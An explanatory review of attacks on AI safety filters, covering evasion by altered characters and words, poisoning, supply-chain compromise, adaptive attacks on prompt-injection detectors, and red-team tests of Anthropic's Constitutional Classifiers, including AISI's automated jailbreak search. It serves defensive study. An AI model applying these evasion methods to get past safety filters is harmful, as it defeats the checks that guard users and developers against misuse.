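# Attacks on AI safety filters: evasion, poisoned training data and compromised suppliers

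## How AI safety filters work and where they can be attacked

A safety filter is a component outside an AI model that decides whether to block requests to the model or answers from it. Large language models, such as Claude, Gemini and the models behind ChatGPT, are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Companies that run them add filters because the models' own training can be bypassed. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer meant to withhold. A model that reads web pages or email is also open to prompt injection, in which text it reads makes it follow someone else's instructions.

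Most filters are trained models too, with the usual weaknesses. An attacker can alter an input so that a trained filter misjudges it (evasion), corrupt the data from which the filter learns (poisoning), or reach the filter through a supplier's software, data or model (supply-chain compromise). Researchers showed in 2004 that altered messages could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

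### The path of a request

A request first reaches an input filter, which reads the prompt. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several of these filters running side by side, each a Claude model prompted or fine-tuned to spot one kind of violation. When a filter flags a prompt, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the main model's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer altogether. When a filter blocks a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the system tells the user and sends the request to a less capable model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

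The request then goes to the main model, which its developer has trained to decline some requests by itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that they built separate monitors at Google DeepMind because this training is too easy to get around. An output filter then reads the answer, often while the model is still writing it. It can catch a harmful reply to a request that looked innocent.

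All of these parts judge one exchange at a time. Traffic-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can expose an influence operation whose individual messages all look ordinary. This kind of monitoring requires someone to keep the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and immediately discarding it cannot work. The company began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found that hard to accept, so Anthropic's scheme for them lets them store the records themselves and has their own staff confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Anthropic also runs classifiers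 offline, outside the live conversation, and pays outsiders who find ways past its filters. OpenAI has built similar safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, with trained refusals, extra protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorized.

The last part is retraining. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and by the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. In August Anthropic loosened its biology filter, which had blocked almost every biology query when Fable 5 launched. Its staff rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, produced new training data from them and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests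 diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Retraining mostly helps the defender, but it also lets anyone who can influence the training examples influence the next version of the filter.

How much a second filter adds depends on whether it misses the same requests as the first. Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, one harmful request in 400 gets past both. If they miss the same requests, one in 20 gets through and the output filter adds nothing. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems can themselves be attacked and may fail together with the model they monitor. This is a concern wherever a company builds its filters from the same family of models that the filters protect.

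### How a classifier reaches its score

The simplest kind of learned filter works in two steps. A model turns the text x into an embedding, e(x), a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The classifier then multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·e(x) + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

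Here w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The filter blocks the request if the score is above a threshold.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two, with w = (2, −1), b = −1 and a threshold of 0.5. A request with the embedding (1.2, 0.3) gives 2 × 1.2 − 0.3 − 1 = 1.1. The sigmoid of 1.1 is 0.75, so the filter blocks the request. A request with the embedding (0.8, 0.7) gives 2 × 0.8 − 0.7 − 1 = −0.1, so its score is 0.475 and it passes. The two requests may differ by a few words. With a threshold of 0.4, the filter would block both.

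Developers collect examples labeled harmful or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the weights w and bias b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible.

Filters in commercial use are still based on this formula. Kramár and colleagues use it for probes, small classifiers that take the main model's internal activations as input instead of a separate embedding. The main model already computes these activations, so a probe needs almost no extra compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula for one part of Anthropic's filters.

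A filter can also miss harmful text because of how it combines its scores over a long prompt. The basic probe at Google DeepMind averages over every token (a word or piece of a word), so a short harmful passage in a very long prompt can barely change the average. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts with probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text. However, their methods did not significantly lower the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

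### Rare harms and false alarms

A filter can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless input, which is a false positive, or let a harmful input through, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other.

A filter with low error rates can still make many mistakes, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a filter with a 1% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate would wrongly flag 9,999 harmless requests and miss 5 harmful ones.

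| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred marks a harmful request. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flag would need about 168 hours to check them all.

The same arithmetic makes accuracy misleading. *Applying Pre-trained Multilingual BERT in Embeddings for Improved Malicious Prompt Injection Attacks (2024)* reports 96.55% accuracy for a classifier of the type above, using embeddings from the language model BERT. On the imaginary traffic, where one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that blocked nothing would be 99.99% accurate. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, has a related problem because it depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set. The best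 classifier in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks (2024)* reached a precision of 0.867 while catching 87% of malicious prompts, but precision measured on a test set with many attacks does not carry over to traffic with so few.

Developers can reduce false alarms by running filters in sequence. Suppose a second filter with the same error rates checks only the 10,094 flagged requests. If its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, it would leave about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms, but miss five more real cases. Independence is a generous assumption, because the flagged requests are the ones that are hard to tell apart. Still, the approach works in practice. Kramár and colleagues used a probe that takes little compute to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. With the language model reading about 8% of the inputs,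 the pair made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues also built in stages, flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, which would be 500 flags in a million requests.

Choosing a filter's threshold means trading false positives against missed harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues give the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic. Anthropic instead set Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, as a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only harmless requests. Anthropic widened the margin for the later Fable 5.1, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A better classifier may explain part of the drop, since it can reduce both kinds of error at once. But Anthropic counts a blocked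 use as a false positive only if the filter "is not intended to block" it, which can leave out harmless requests blocked by the deliberate margin. False positive rates from two developers are therefore comparable only if both define "harmless" the same way.

### Names for the attacks

The terms used to classify these attacks come from work on spam and network intrusion. Most machine learning assumes that the data a model receives in use resembles the data it was trained on. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes two ways an attacker can break this assumption. A "Causative" attack influences the training data, while an "Exploratory" attack exploits mistakes the trained model already makes, without affecting its training.

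They also classify attacks by what the attacker gains. An "Integrity" attack gets something harmful past the filter as a false negative. An "Availability" attack makes the filter block legitimate use through false positives, and their example is a merchant who wants a security system to treat a competitor's customers as intruders. Attacks may also be "Targeted" at one particular input or "Indiscriminate". Retraining on incoming mail helps a spam filter keep up with new spam, but it also lets a sender plant messages that prepare the filter to accept a later advertisement or teach it to reject normal correspondence.

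In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues describe the same attacks in the terms most researchers now use. They call Causative attacks poisoning and the main kind of Exploratory attack evasion. An input altered for evasion is called an adversarial example. It makes the classifier err but keeps its original meaning or effect. The report keeps integrity and availability as names for the attacker's goals, but its definition of availability covers any disruption of other people's access to a system, including slowing it down. For systems that generate text, it adds another goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner placed on the system. A successful jailbreak can therefore both violate the filter's integrity, by making it give a wrong answer, and enable misuse of the main model.

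Poisoning can also leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret feature. Backdoors are unusual in that the attacker typically must influence both the training data and the later input.

The toy classifier shows how the attacks differ. Evasion changes e(x) by rewording the request at (1.2, 0.3) until its embedding lies nearer to (0.8, 0.7), where it passes the unchanged filter. Poisoning changes w and b. If corrupted examples pushed b from −1 to −2.2, the original request would score 0.475 and pass with no rewording. A supply-chain compromise could replace any part of the filter, including the model that computes e(x) or the program that compares the score with the threshold. Testing the filter on altered prompts would reveal little about poisoning or supply-chain compromise.

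Poisoning and supply-chain compromise have both occurred outside toy examples. In an early study, researchers slowly poisoned a network anomaly detector, and in 2026 attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, software that connects applications to language models. NIST defines supply-chain attacks more narrowly than everyday usage does. Its category concentrates on poisoned data and models and leaves ordinary software break-ins to conventional security, but a defender has to deal with both.

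Researchers use the terms evasion, poisoning and supply-chain attacks whether the target is a chatbot or the filter in front of it. "Meta-adversarial" is not an established term for attacks on the defence itself, and the NIST glossary has no entry for it.

### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of these attacks depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In the toy case, the attacker can read off w = (2, −1) and see which changes to the embedding lower the score. The attacker must still find a sentence that has the desired embedding and makes the same request, which is often harder.

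With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Some systems return a score, which reveals whether a change helped. Others return only the verdict, but Vassilev and colleagues report that even then, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Gray-box access covers everything between black-box and white-box access, such as knowing a filter's design but not its weights.

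These categories overlap in practice. An attack developed on one model often works on another, so attackers can use a freely downloadable model to prepare an attack on a hidden one. Real attackers may skip these methods and use simpler ones. In one study described in the NIST taxonomy, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple image edits rather than optimization.

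White-box tests are still useful to a defender because they show the worst case. Adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it, are useful for the same reason. Tramèr and colleagues designed adaptive tests for 13 published defences against adversarial examples and got around all 13.

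## Altered prompts against six prompt-injection detectors

A prompt-injection detector is a safety filter that labels text as an attack or harmless. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors by altering known attacks and counting how many got through. Five are open models that anyone can download: two versions of a detector from the security company Protect AI, Meta's Prompt Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect, and a detector from Vijil. The sixth, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, is a commercial service that returns a verdict but no score.

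The researchers altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, using twelve methods that change characters and eight that replace or misspell influential words. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each detector missed, averaged separately for each of these two kinds of method. Protect AI does not offer the second version of its detector for jailbreaks, and Nvidia's detects only jailbreaks, so half of each of those two rows is empty.

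| Detector | Injections, unaltered | Characters changed | Words changed | Jailbreaks, unaltered | Characters changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41 | 72 | 63 | 10 | 60 | 13 |
| Protect AI v1 | 62 | 77 | 95 | 1 | 51 | 24 |
| Protect AI v2 | 16 | 20 | 68 | – | – | – |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0 | 70 | 3 | 0 | 73 | 13 |
| Vijil | 1 | 88 | 15 | 0 | 92 | 36 |
| NeMo Guard | – | – | – | 13 | 73 | 65 |

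Changing characters mostly worked better than changing words. One of the twelve character changes got every attack past every detector, which is where the study's figure of "up to 100%" comes from. The weakest of the twelve got 27% of injections and 8% of jailbreaks through, barely more than the detectors missed when the prompts were unaltered.

The unaltered columns matter because Hackett and colleagues count any altered attack that gets through as a success, apparently including those the detector would have missed anyway. Azure Prompt Shield missed 63% of injections after word changes, but it had missed 41% before them. On jailbreaks, its misses rose from 10% to 13%, or about two prompts out of 78. The comparison for injections is rough because the unaltered percentages only fit a total of 650, the number of attacks in the dataset before the researchers removed the jailbreaks, while the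 altered percentages are shares of 476. The comparison is clearest for Prompt Guard, which caught nearly all unaltered attacks, then missed 70% of injections with changed characters and 3% with changed words.

Protect AI's second version had the opposite weakness, so judging by these averages, running it together with Prompt Guard could help. The pair would still have missed the only character change that evaded all six detectors.

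It is less clear how many of the altered prompts still worked as attacks. Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check this rigorously. In one of their published examples, the alteration replaced the word that made the request improper, so a detector that passed the new version was arguably correct.

The study also tested whether an open detector helps an attacker against a closed one. Azure Prompt Shield gives no score, so an attacker cannot easily tell which words affect its verdict. The researchers used Protect AI's second version to rank the words, then sent the altered prompts to Azure. The success rate rose by about six percentage points on average for injections and by less than two for jailbreaks, or roughly one extra jailbreak prompt out of 78. The gain is modest and comes from a single pair of detectors, and Hackett and colleagues do not know why the method works.

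### Why the main model still understands the text

Computers store text as numbered characters. Two letters that look identical can have different numbers, and some characters are invisible. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A familiar word usually forms one or two tokens. Adding a few unusual characters breaks the word into different pieces, and if those pieces were rare in a detector's training data, the detector may give the text a very different embedding. In the toy classifier described earlier, that is enough to move a request across the threshold.

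The main model goes through the same steps, but it has learned from vastly more text, including typing errors, foreign scripts and encoded passages, so it can often recover what the writer meant. The detectors are far smaller and learned from much narrower collections of text. Protect AI's have 184 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Hackett and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the differences in training data and to design limits such as how much text a detector can take in. The current version of Prompt Guard takes 512 tokens at a time, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which advises developers to split longer prompts and scan the pieces in parallel.

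Word changes, by contrast, work because a detector trained on a limited range of attacks can come to rely on a few telltale words. Replacing one with a synonym then lowers the detector's score, although the request still means the same to a person or a large language model.

Training seems to make a large difference to how many altered prompts a detector misses. The two versions of Protect AI's detector start from the same base model, but the first missed 77% of injections with changed characters and the second missed only 20%. The improvement was much smaller for injections with changed words, where the miss rate fell from 95% to 68%.

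### Vendors' changes and detector scores in 2026

Several of the researchers work for Mindgard, a company that sells security tests for AI products. Mindgard began reporting the Azure weaknesses to Microsoft in March 2024. Microsoft rated the problem as moderate and had stronger mitigations in place by October 2024, according to Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*. Hackett and colleagues give no date for their Azure tests, so their figures may describe the service before or after those mitigations. In 2025 Microsoft added a feature called Spotlighting to Prompt Shields. Spotlighting separates trusted instructions from untrusted material such as documents and emails, so it does more to address injections hidden in documents than odd characters.

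Meta replaced Prompt Guard and tells developers to move to the new version. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the changes include a tokenizer that better resists manipulated spaces and fragmented words, more training data, and a training objective meant to reduce false positives.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and the second version of Protect AI's detector. Protect AI's detector caught 86% of ordinary injections and 91% of a set with altered characters. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% and 32%. The alterations lowered Prompt Guard 2's detection rate by only about five points, so Meta's hardening may well work, but the detector also missed most of the unaltered attacks. The original Prompt Guard had caught almost all the unaltered attacks in the earlier study. Meta's effort to reduce false positives may explain part of the difference, though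 the two studies used different attacks.

When Shire and Kim lowered the threshold of Protect AI's detector from 0.5 to 0.002, it caught 97% of the altered attacks. It also blocked 32% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to resemble attacks, up from 22%.

### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Attackers can also write a new request instead of altering an old one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models, which are language models trained to act as safety filters. The 1,445 test prompts covered 21 categories and came mostly from public collections. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the prompts from public collections but 33.8% on those Young wrote for the study.

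The guard should have refused 135 of the 145 new prompts and allowed the other 10. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, so Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop is far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the other drops are misleading because the two sets contain different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 are harmless conversations, so a guard that lets nearly everything through still gets those right, but it gets almost nothing right on the new set. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B is the extreme case. Its accuracy fell from 51% to 25%, but Young's totals imply that it was about equally poor at catching harmful prompts in both sets, with a rate of about 21% or 22% on the public prompts and between 19% and 27% on the new ones. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones,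 so the different mix doesn't explain its drop.

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's training data may have included the public prompts, a problem researchers call contamination. Young infers this from the scores, without having examined any training data, and accepts that the gap could have other causes, such as a difference in style. Most of the public prompts are openly harmful requests, whereas the new ones, which Young wrote to get past guards, present the request as research or company business.

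Some of the labels are also disputable. One published example is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, which most safety advisers would gladly answer. If the guards let through many prompts like that, part of the drop reflects Young's strict labels. The sources listed for the test set also add up to 1,545 prompts, which is 100 too many. The safest conclusion is that a high score on public prompts is weak evidence of how well a guard handles new kinds of politely worded requests.

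Two of the guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young treats this as a way for a safety tool to produce harmful content. In most systems, however, a program checks the guard's output for a verdict, and users never see the text. The practical risk is that the program finds no verdict, and the outcome then depends on whether it blocks or allows the request.

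### Why published figures fail under adaptive tests

A fixed set of attacks, even a new one, does not adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and let attackers adjust to each one. Their automated attackers tried an input, then used the defended system's response to choose the next one. Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time, although developers had reported failure rates close to zero for most of the 12.

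Adaptive attacks raised success rates most against defenses that had originally been tested on a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested their own implementation of a published version of Spotlighting, so Microsoft's product may behave differently. Standard attacks from a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

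Four of the defences were detectors. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against an academic detector called PIGuard. An attack counted as successful only if the main model also carried out the attacker's task, so these results show that a prompt can evade a detector and still work, which was in doubt for Hackett and colleagues' altered prompts.

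Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, with no odd characters and no open attempt to override the user. A detector that checks such a note on its own has little evidence of an attack, and one strict enough to flag it would also flag a lot of ordinary correspondence. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either.

People did even better than the automated attackers. More than 500 entrants competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every defence they faced. On a subset of the challenges that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human entrants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

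The attacker in these tests was very well equipped. The automated search could see each detector's confidence score, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all. A company can withhold scores and suspend accounts that send hundreds of similar prompts. These measures don't improve the detector, but they make the search slower and easier to notice. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a cheap way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

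### Defences and their limits

**Text normalisation** converts text to a standard form before the detector reads it. A normaliser can delete invisible characters and replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones, which removes many of the character changes that Hackett and colleagues tried. It works best if the main model receives the cleaned text too, since an attacker could exploit any difference between what the two models read. The drawback is that unusual characters are often legitimate, for example in other languages, mathematics and code.

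Normalisation also does nothing about changes that leave valid text behind. A normaliser can strip out invisible characters, but it cannot easily turn a number written in words back into digits. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) describes a system that removes personal data from prompts before a model sees them. Invisible characters defeated its simple rule-based detector 99.7% of the time. A trained detector missed less than 1% of cases for six of eight kinds of alteration, but 18% and 28% for the other two, which removed features it relied on, such as digits.

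**Adversarial training** adds altered attacks, correctly labelled, to the training data. Shire and Kim trained three detectors of their own on data that included altered characters, and these caught 97% to 99% of attacks altered in the same ways. As they point out, this shows robustness only to known alterations. Their tests also included no attackers who adapted to the detectors.

In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) tested an attack that adds text to a harmful request to mislead the guard about what it is judging. The attack worked 75% of the time against one guard model. After retraining, the same type of attack worked about 1% of the time, even with wording held back from the training. Kanwat then ran an automated search that adapted to the retrained guard, and it got 47 of 50 harmful requests through, usually with an arrangement that the training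 had not covered. For 26 of those 47, the search could also succeed with harmless text of no special form, so training on more examples of the original attack would not have fixed the weakness.

Nasr and colleagues draw a distinction that explains this pattern. Training on a fixed stock of attacks teaches the filter about that stock. The stronger method looks for new attacks on the current version of the filter at every step of training. In symbols, it chooses the filter's weights θ to minimise

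average over training prompts x of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(θ, x′) ]

Here S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the developer wants to guard against, and the loss is high when the filter gives the wrong answer. The inner step finds the altered version with the highest loss under the current filter, and the outer step adjusts the filter to reduce that loss. In image recognition, this has made models robust, but only to the kinds of change included in S. For text, the search is slow and S is hard to write down, because people can phrase the same request in so many ways.

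**Certified robustness** uses proof instead of testing. A certificate for a prompt x proves that no change within a stated set S(x) can alter the filter's verdict. In the toy classifier, the request at (1.2, 0.3) has a total of 1.1 before the sigmoid, and the filter blocks it as long as the total stays above 0. Moving the embedding by a distance d can lower the total by at most d times the length of w, which is √5, or about 2.24. So no move shorter than 1.1 / 2.24 ≈ 0.49 can get the request through. The request at (0.8, 0.7), which passes, is 0.57 away, just outside that guaranteed range.

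That guarantee covers distances between embeddings, but an attacker changes words, and one synonym might move the embedding by 0.1 or by 2. A useful certificate for text therefore has to cover changes to the text itself, such as adding up to 20 tokens at the end. A filter can provide that guarantee by checking the full prompt and every version with 1 to 20 tokens cut from the end, then blocking the prompt if it flags any of them. If the filter flags a harmful request without added tokens, it will also block that request with up to 20 tokens added at the end, because one of the shortened versions is the original request.

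The filter must run 21 checks instead of one, and each can raise a false alarm. At a false positive rate of 1% per check, it would block 19% of harmless prompts if the errors were independent. Errors on nearly identical texts tend to coincide, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 1%. The proof also does not cover rewordings, changes elsewhere in the prompt, or harmful requests that the filter misses in their original form. Most of the new prompts in Young's test were of this last kind.

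There is only weak evidence that **larger guard models** solve the problem of detectors that understand less than the models they protect. In Young's comparison, Google's ShieldGemma was more accurate with 2 billion parameters (62.4%) than with 9 billion (54.7%), and Llama Guard 3 was more accurate with 1 billion (59.9%) than with 8 billion (48.4%). The small Llama Guard caught 58% of harmful prompts and the large one 22%, but the small one also blocked 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the large one. Much of the difference may come from how readily each model labels prompts unsafe, so these results do not show that small models understand harm better.

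Kanwat's figures for current guards, measured without an attack, have the same problem. The smallest, a Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, missed 11% of harmful prompts and flagged 28% of harmless ones. The largest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard with 20 billion, missed 44% and flagged 12%. To find out whether size helps, researchers would have to set the guards' thresholds to give the same false positive rate and then compare their miss rates. The strongest form of Kanwat's attack got past the largest guard on every harmful prompt it had flagged without the attack.

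## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under expert testing

Constitutional Classifiers are safety filters that Anthropic developed to keep its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People and programs have attacked them for thousands of hours, adapting their methods to the filters. The results are a better guide to what a well-funded filter can withstand than a score on a fixed list of prompts.

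In most of the tests, testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, chose that target because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A method that works on one question but fails on the next is therefore of little use to a novice.

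### From a list of rules to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe what the filter should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what it should block, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. The rules on what to allow are meant to keep the filter from blocking harmless requests.

A language model without safety training uses the rules to write questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless questions. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, as it did with Fable 5's biology filter.

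The original system had two filters, both fine-tuned language models. The input filter read the prompt, and had also learned to block prompts that asked for an answer in code. The output filter read only the answer and gave a new score after every token:

score after t tokens = sigmoid(z_t)

Here z_t is a number that the filter computes from the first t tokens, and the score estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the answer stops there. Users have already read the text before that point, so the filter has to react early. But because it checks the score at every token, a 500-token answer gives it 500 chances to raise a false alarm.

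### The human tests of early 2025

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Of these, 183 actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so Anthropic cites "over 3,000 hours". No participant got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

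One report looked like a successful attack at first. The output filter had correctly flagged the answer, but up to 128 more tokens, enough for a long paragraph, got through because of a bug in the surrounding software that better training of the filter would not have fixed.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for everyday use. Anthropic tested an improved version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

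In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public test with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 serious participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The public test made some things easier for attackers. An automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours with the prototype, but the true rate could still have been as high as one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence and assuming equally skilled testers. The public test's rate of one in 3,700 hours is below that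 limit, so it does not show that these filters were weaker than the prototype.

### The successor of January 2026

The older system judged the prompt and the answer separately. Testers exploited this by scattering a forbidden request through a longer, harmless-looking text, or by having the model write an answer that made sense only alongside the prompt. Such tricks can also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The loss varies so much that a future trick might reduce accuracy far less.

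Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing power than the two older filters. Anthropic then reduced the computing power needed in two steps. In the first, a small model screened all traffic and passed about 10% to a larger one. In the final version, a probe on Claude's activations does the screening and passes on about 5.5%.

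The table gives the results for all four systems. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
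| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the vulnerability counts are so small. At the older system's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak.

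Cunningham and colleagues overstate the improvement by comparing the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The 0.38% was a noisy estimate from 5,000 conversations, and in their own comparison the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its 0.05% rate comes from a month in which the filter scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background.

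Much of the design work went into making the probe usable on an answer that is still being written. A probe can react strongly to a single odd token, so in training it averages its totals over 16 tokens:

average at token t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens each have a total of −3 and one has a total of 9. The 9 alone would give a score of almost 1 and end the answer, but the average over all 16 tokens is −2.25, which gives a score of 0.10. If each of the 16 tokens had a total of 1, the score would be 0.73. The probe therefore gives a higher score to sustained evidence than to a brief spike.

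Another difficulty is that the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues weight each position in proportion to exp(average), so a position with an average of 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with −2. This weighting almost removes the penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, and it heavily penalises any confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

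For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines both opinions:

final total = 0.55 × probe total + 0.45 × classifier total

Combining a classifier with a probe, which reads the main model's internal activations, works better than combining two separate classifiers. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Adding a probe therefore seems to be one way to get a second filter that misses different attacks from the first.

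### An automated search by the UK AI Security Institute

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a harder test in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. AISI researchers wrote a program that altered the text accompanying a harmful question. The program's only feedback was whether the filter blocked the result. It found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and for the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5.

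| | Anthropic's classifiers | GPT-5's input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 660,000 | about 800,000 |
| Cost | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score on new questions | 25.5%, or 68% with better prompting | 75.6% |

The score is based on the specific technical details in the answers. The questions were about biological misuse and had not been used in the program's search. Without the attack, the average score against Anthropic's system was 0%.

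The low prices are misleading on their own. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The accounts were exempt from bans. The program attacked only the filters. The researchers used a basic human-written jailbreak to get past the main model's refusals, which they say is much easier. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with less time and smaller budgets.

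Still, AISI's program succeeded with only one bit of information per query, whether the filter blocked it. Any filter that blocks queries has to reveal that much, so the test undermines the common assumption that limiting attackers to black-box access prevents automated attacks. Withholding scores does slow attackers down, and earlier automated methods failed without them.

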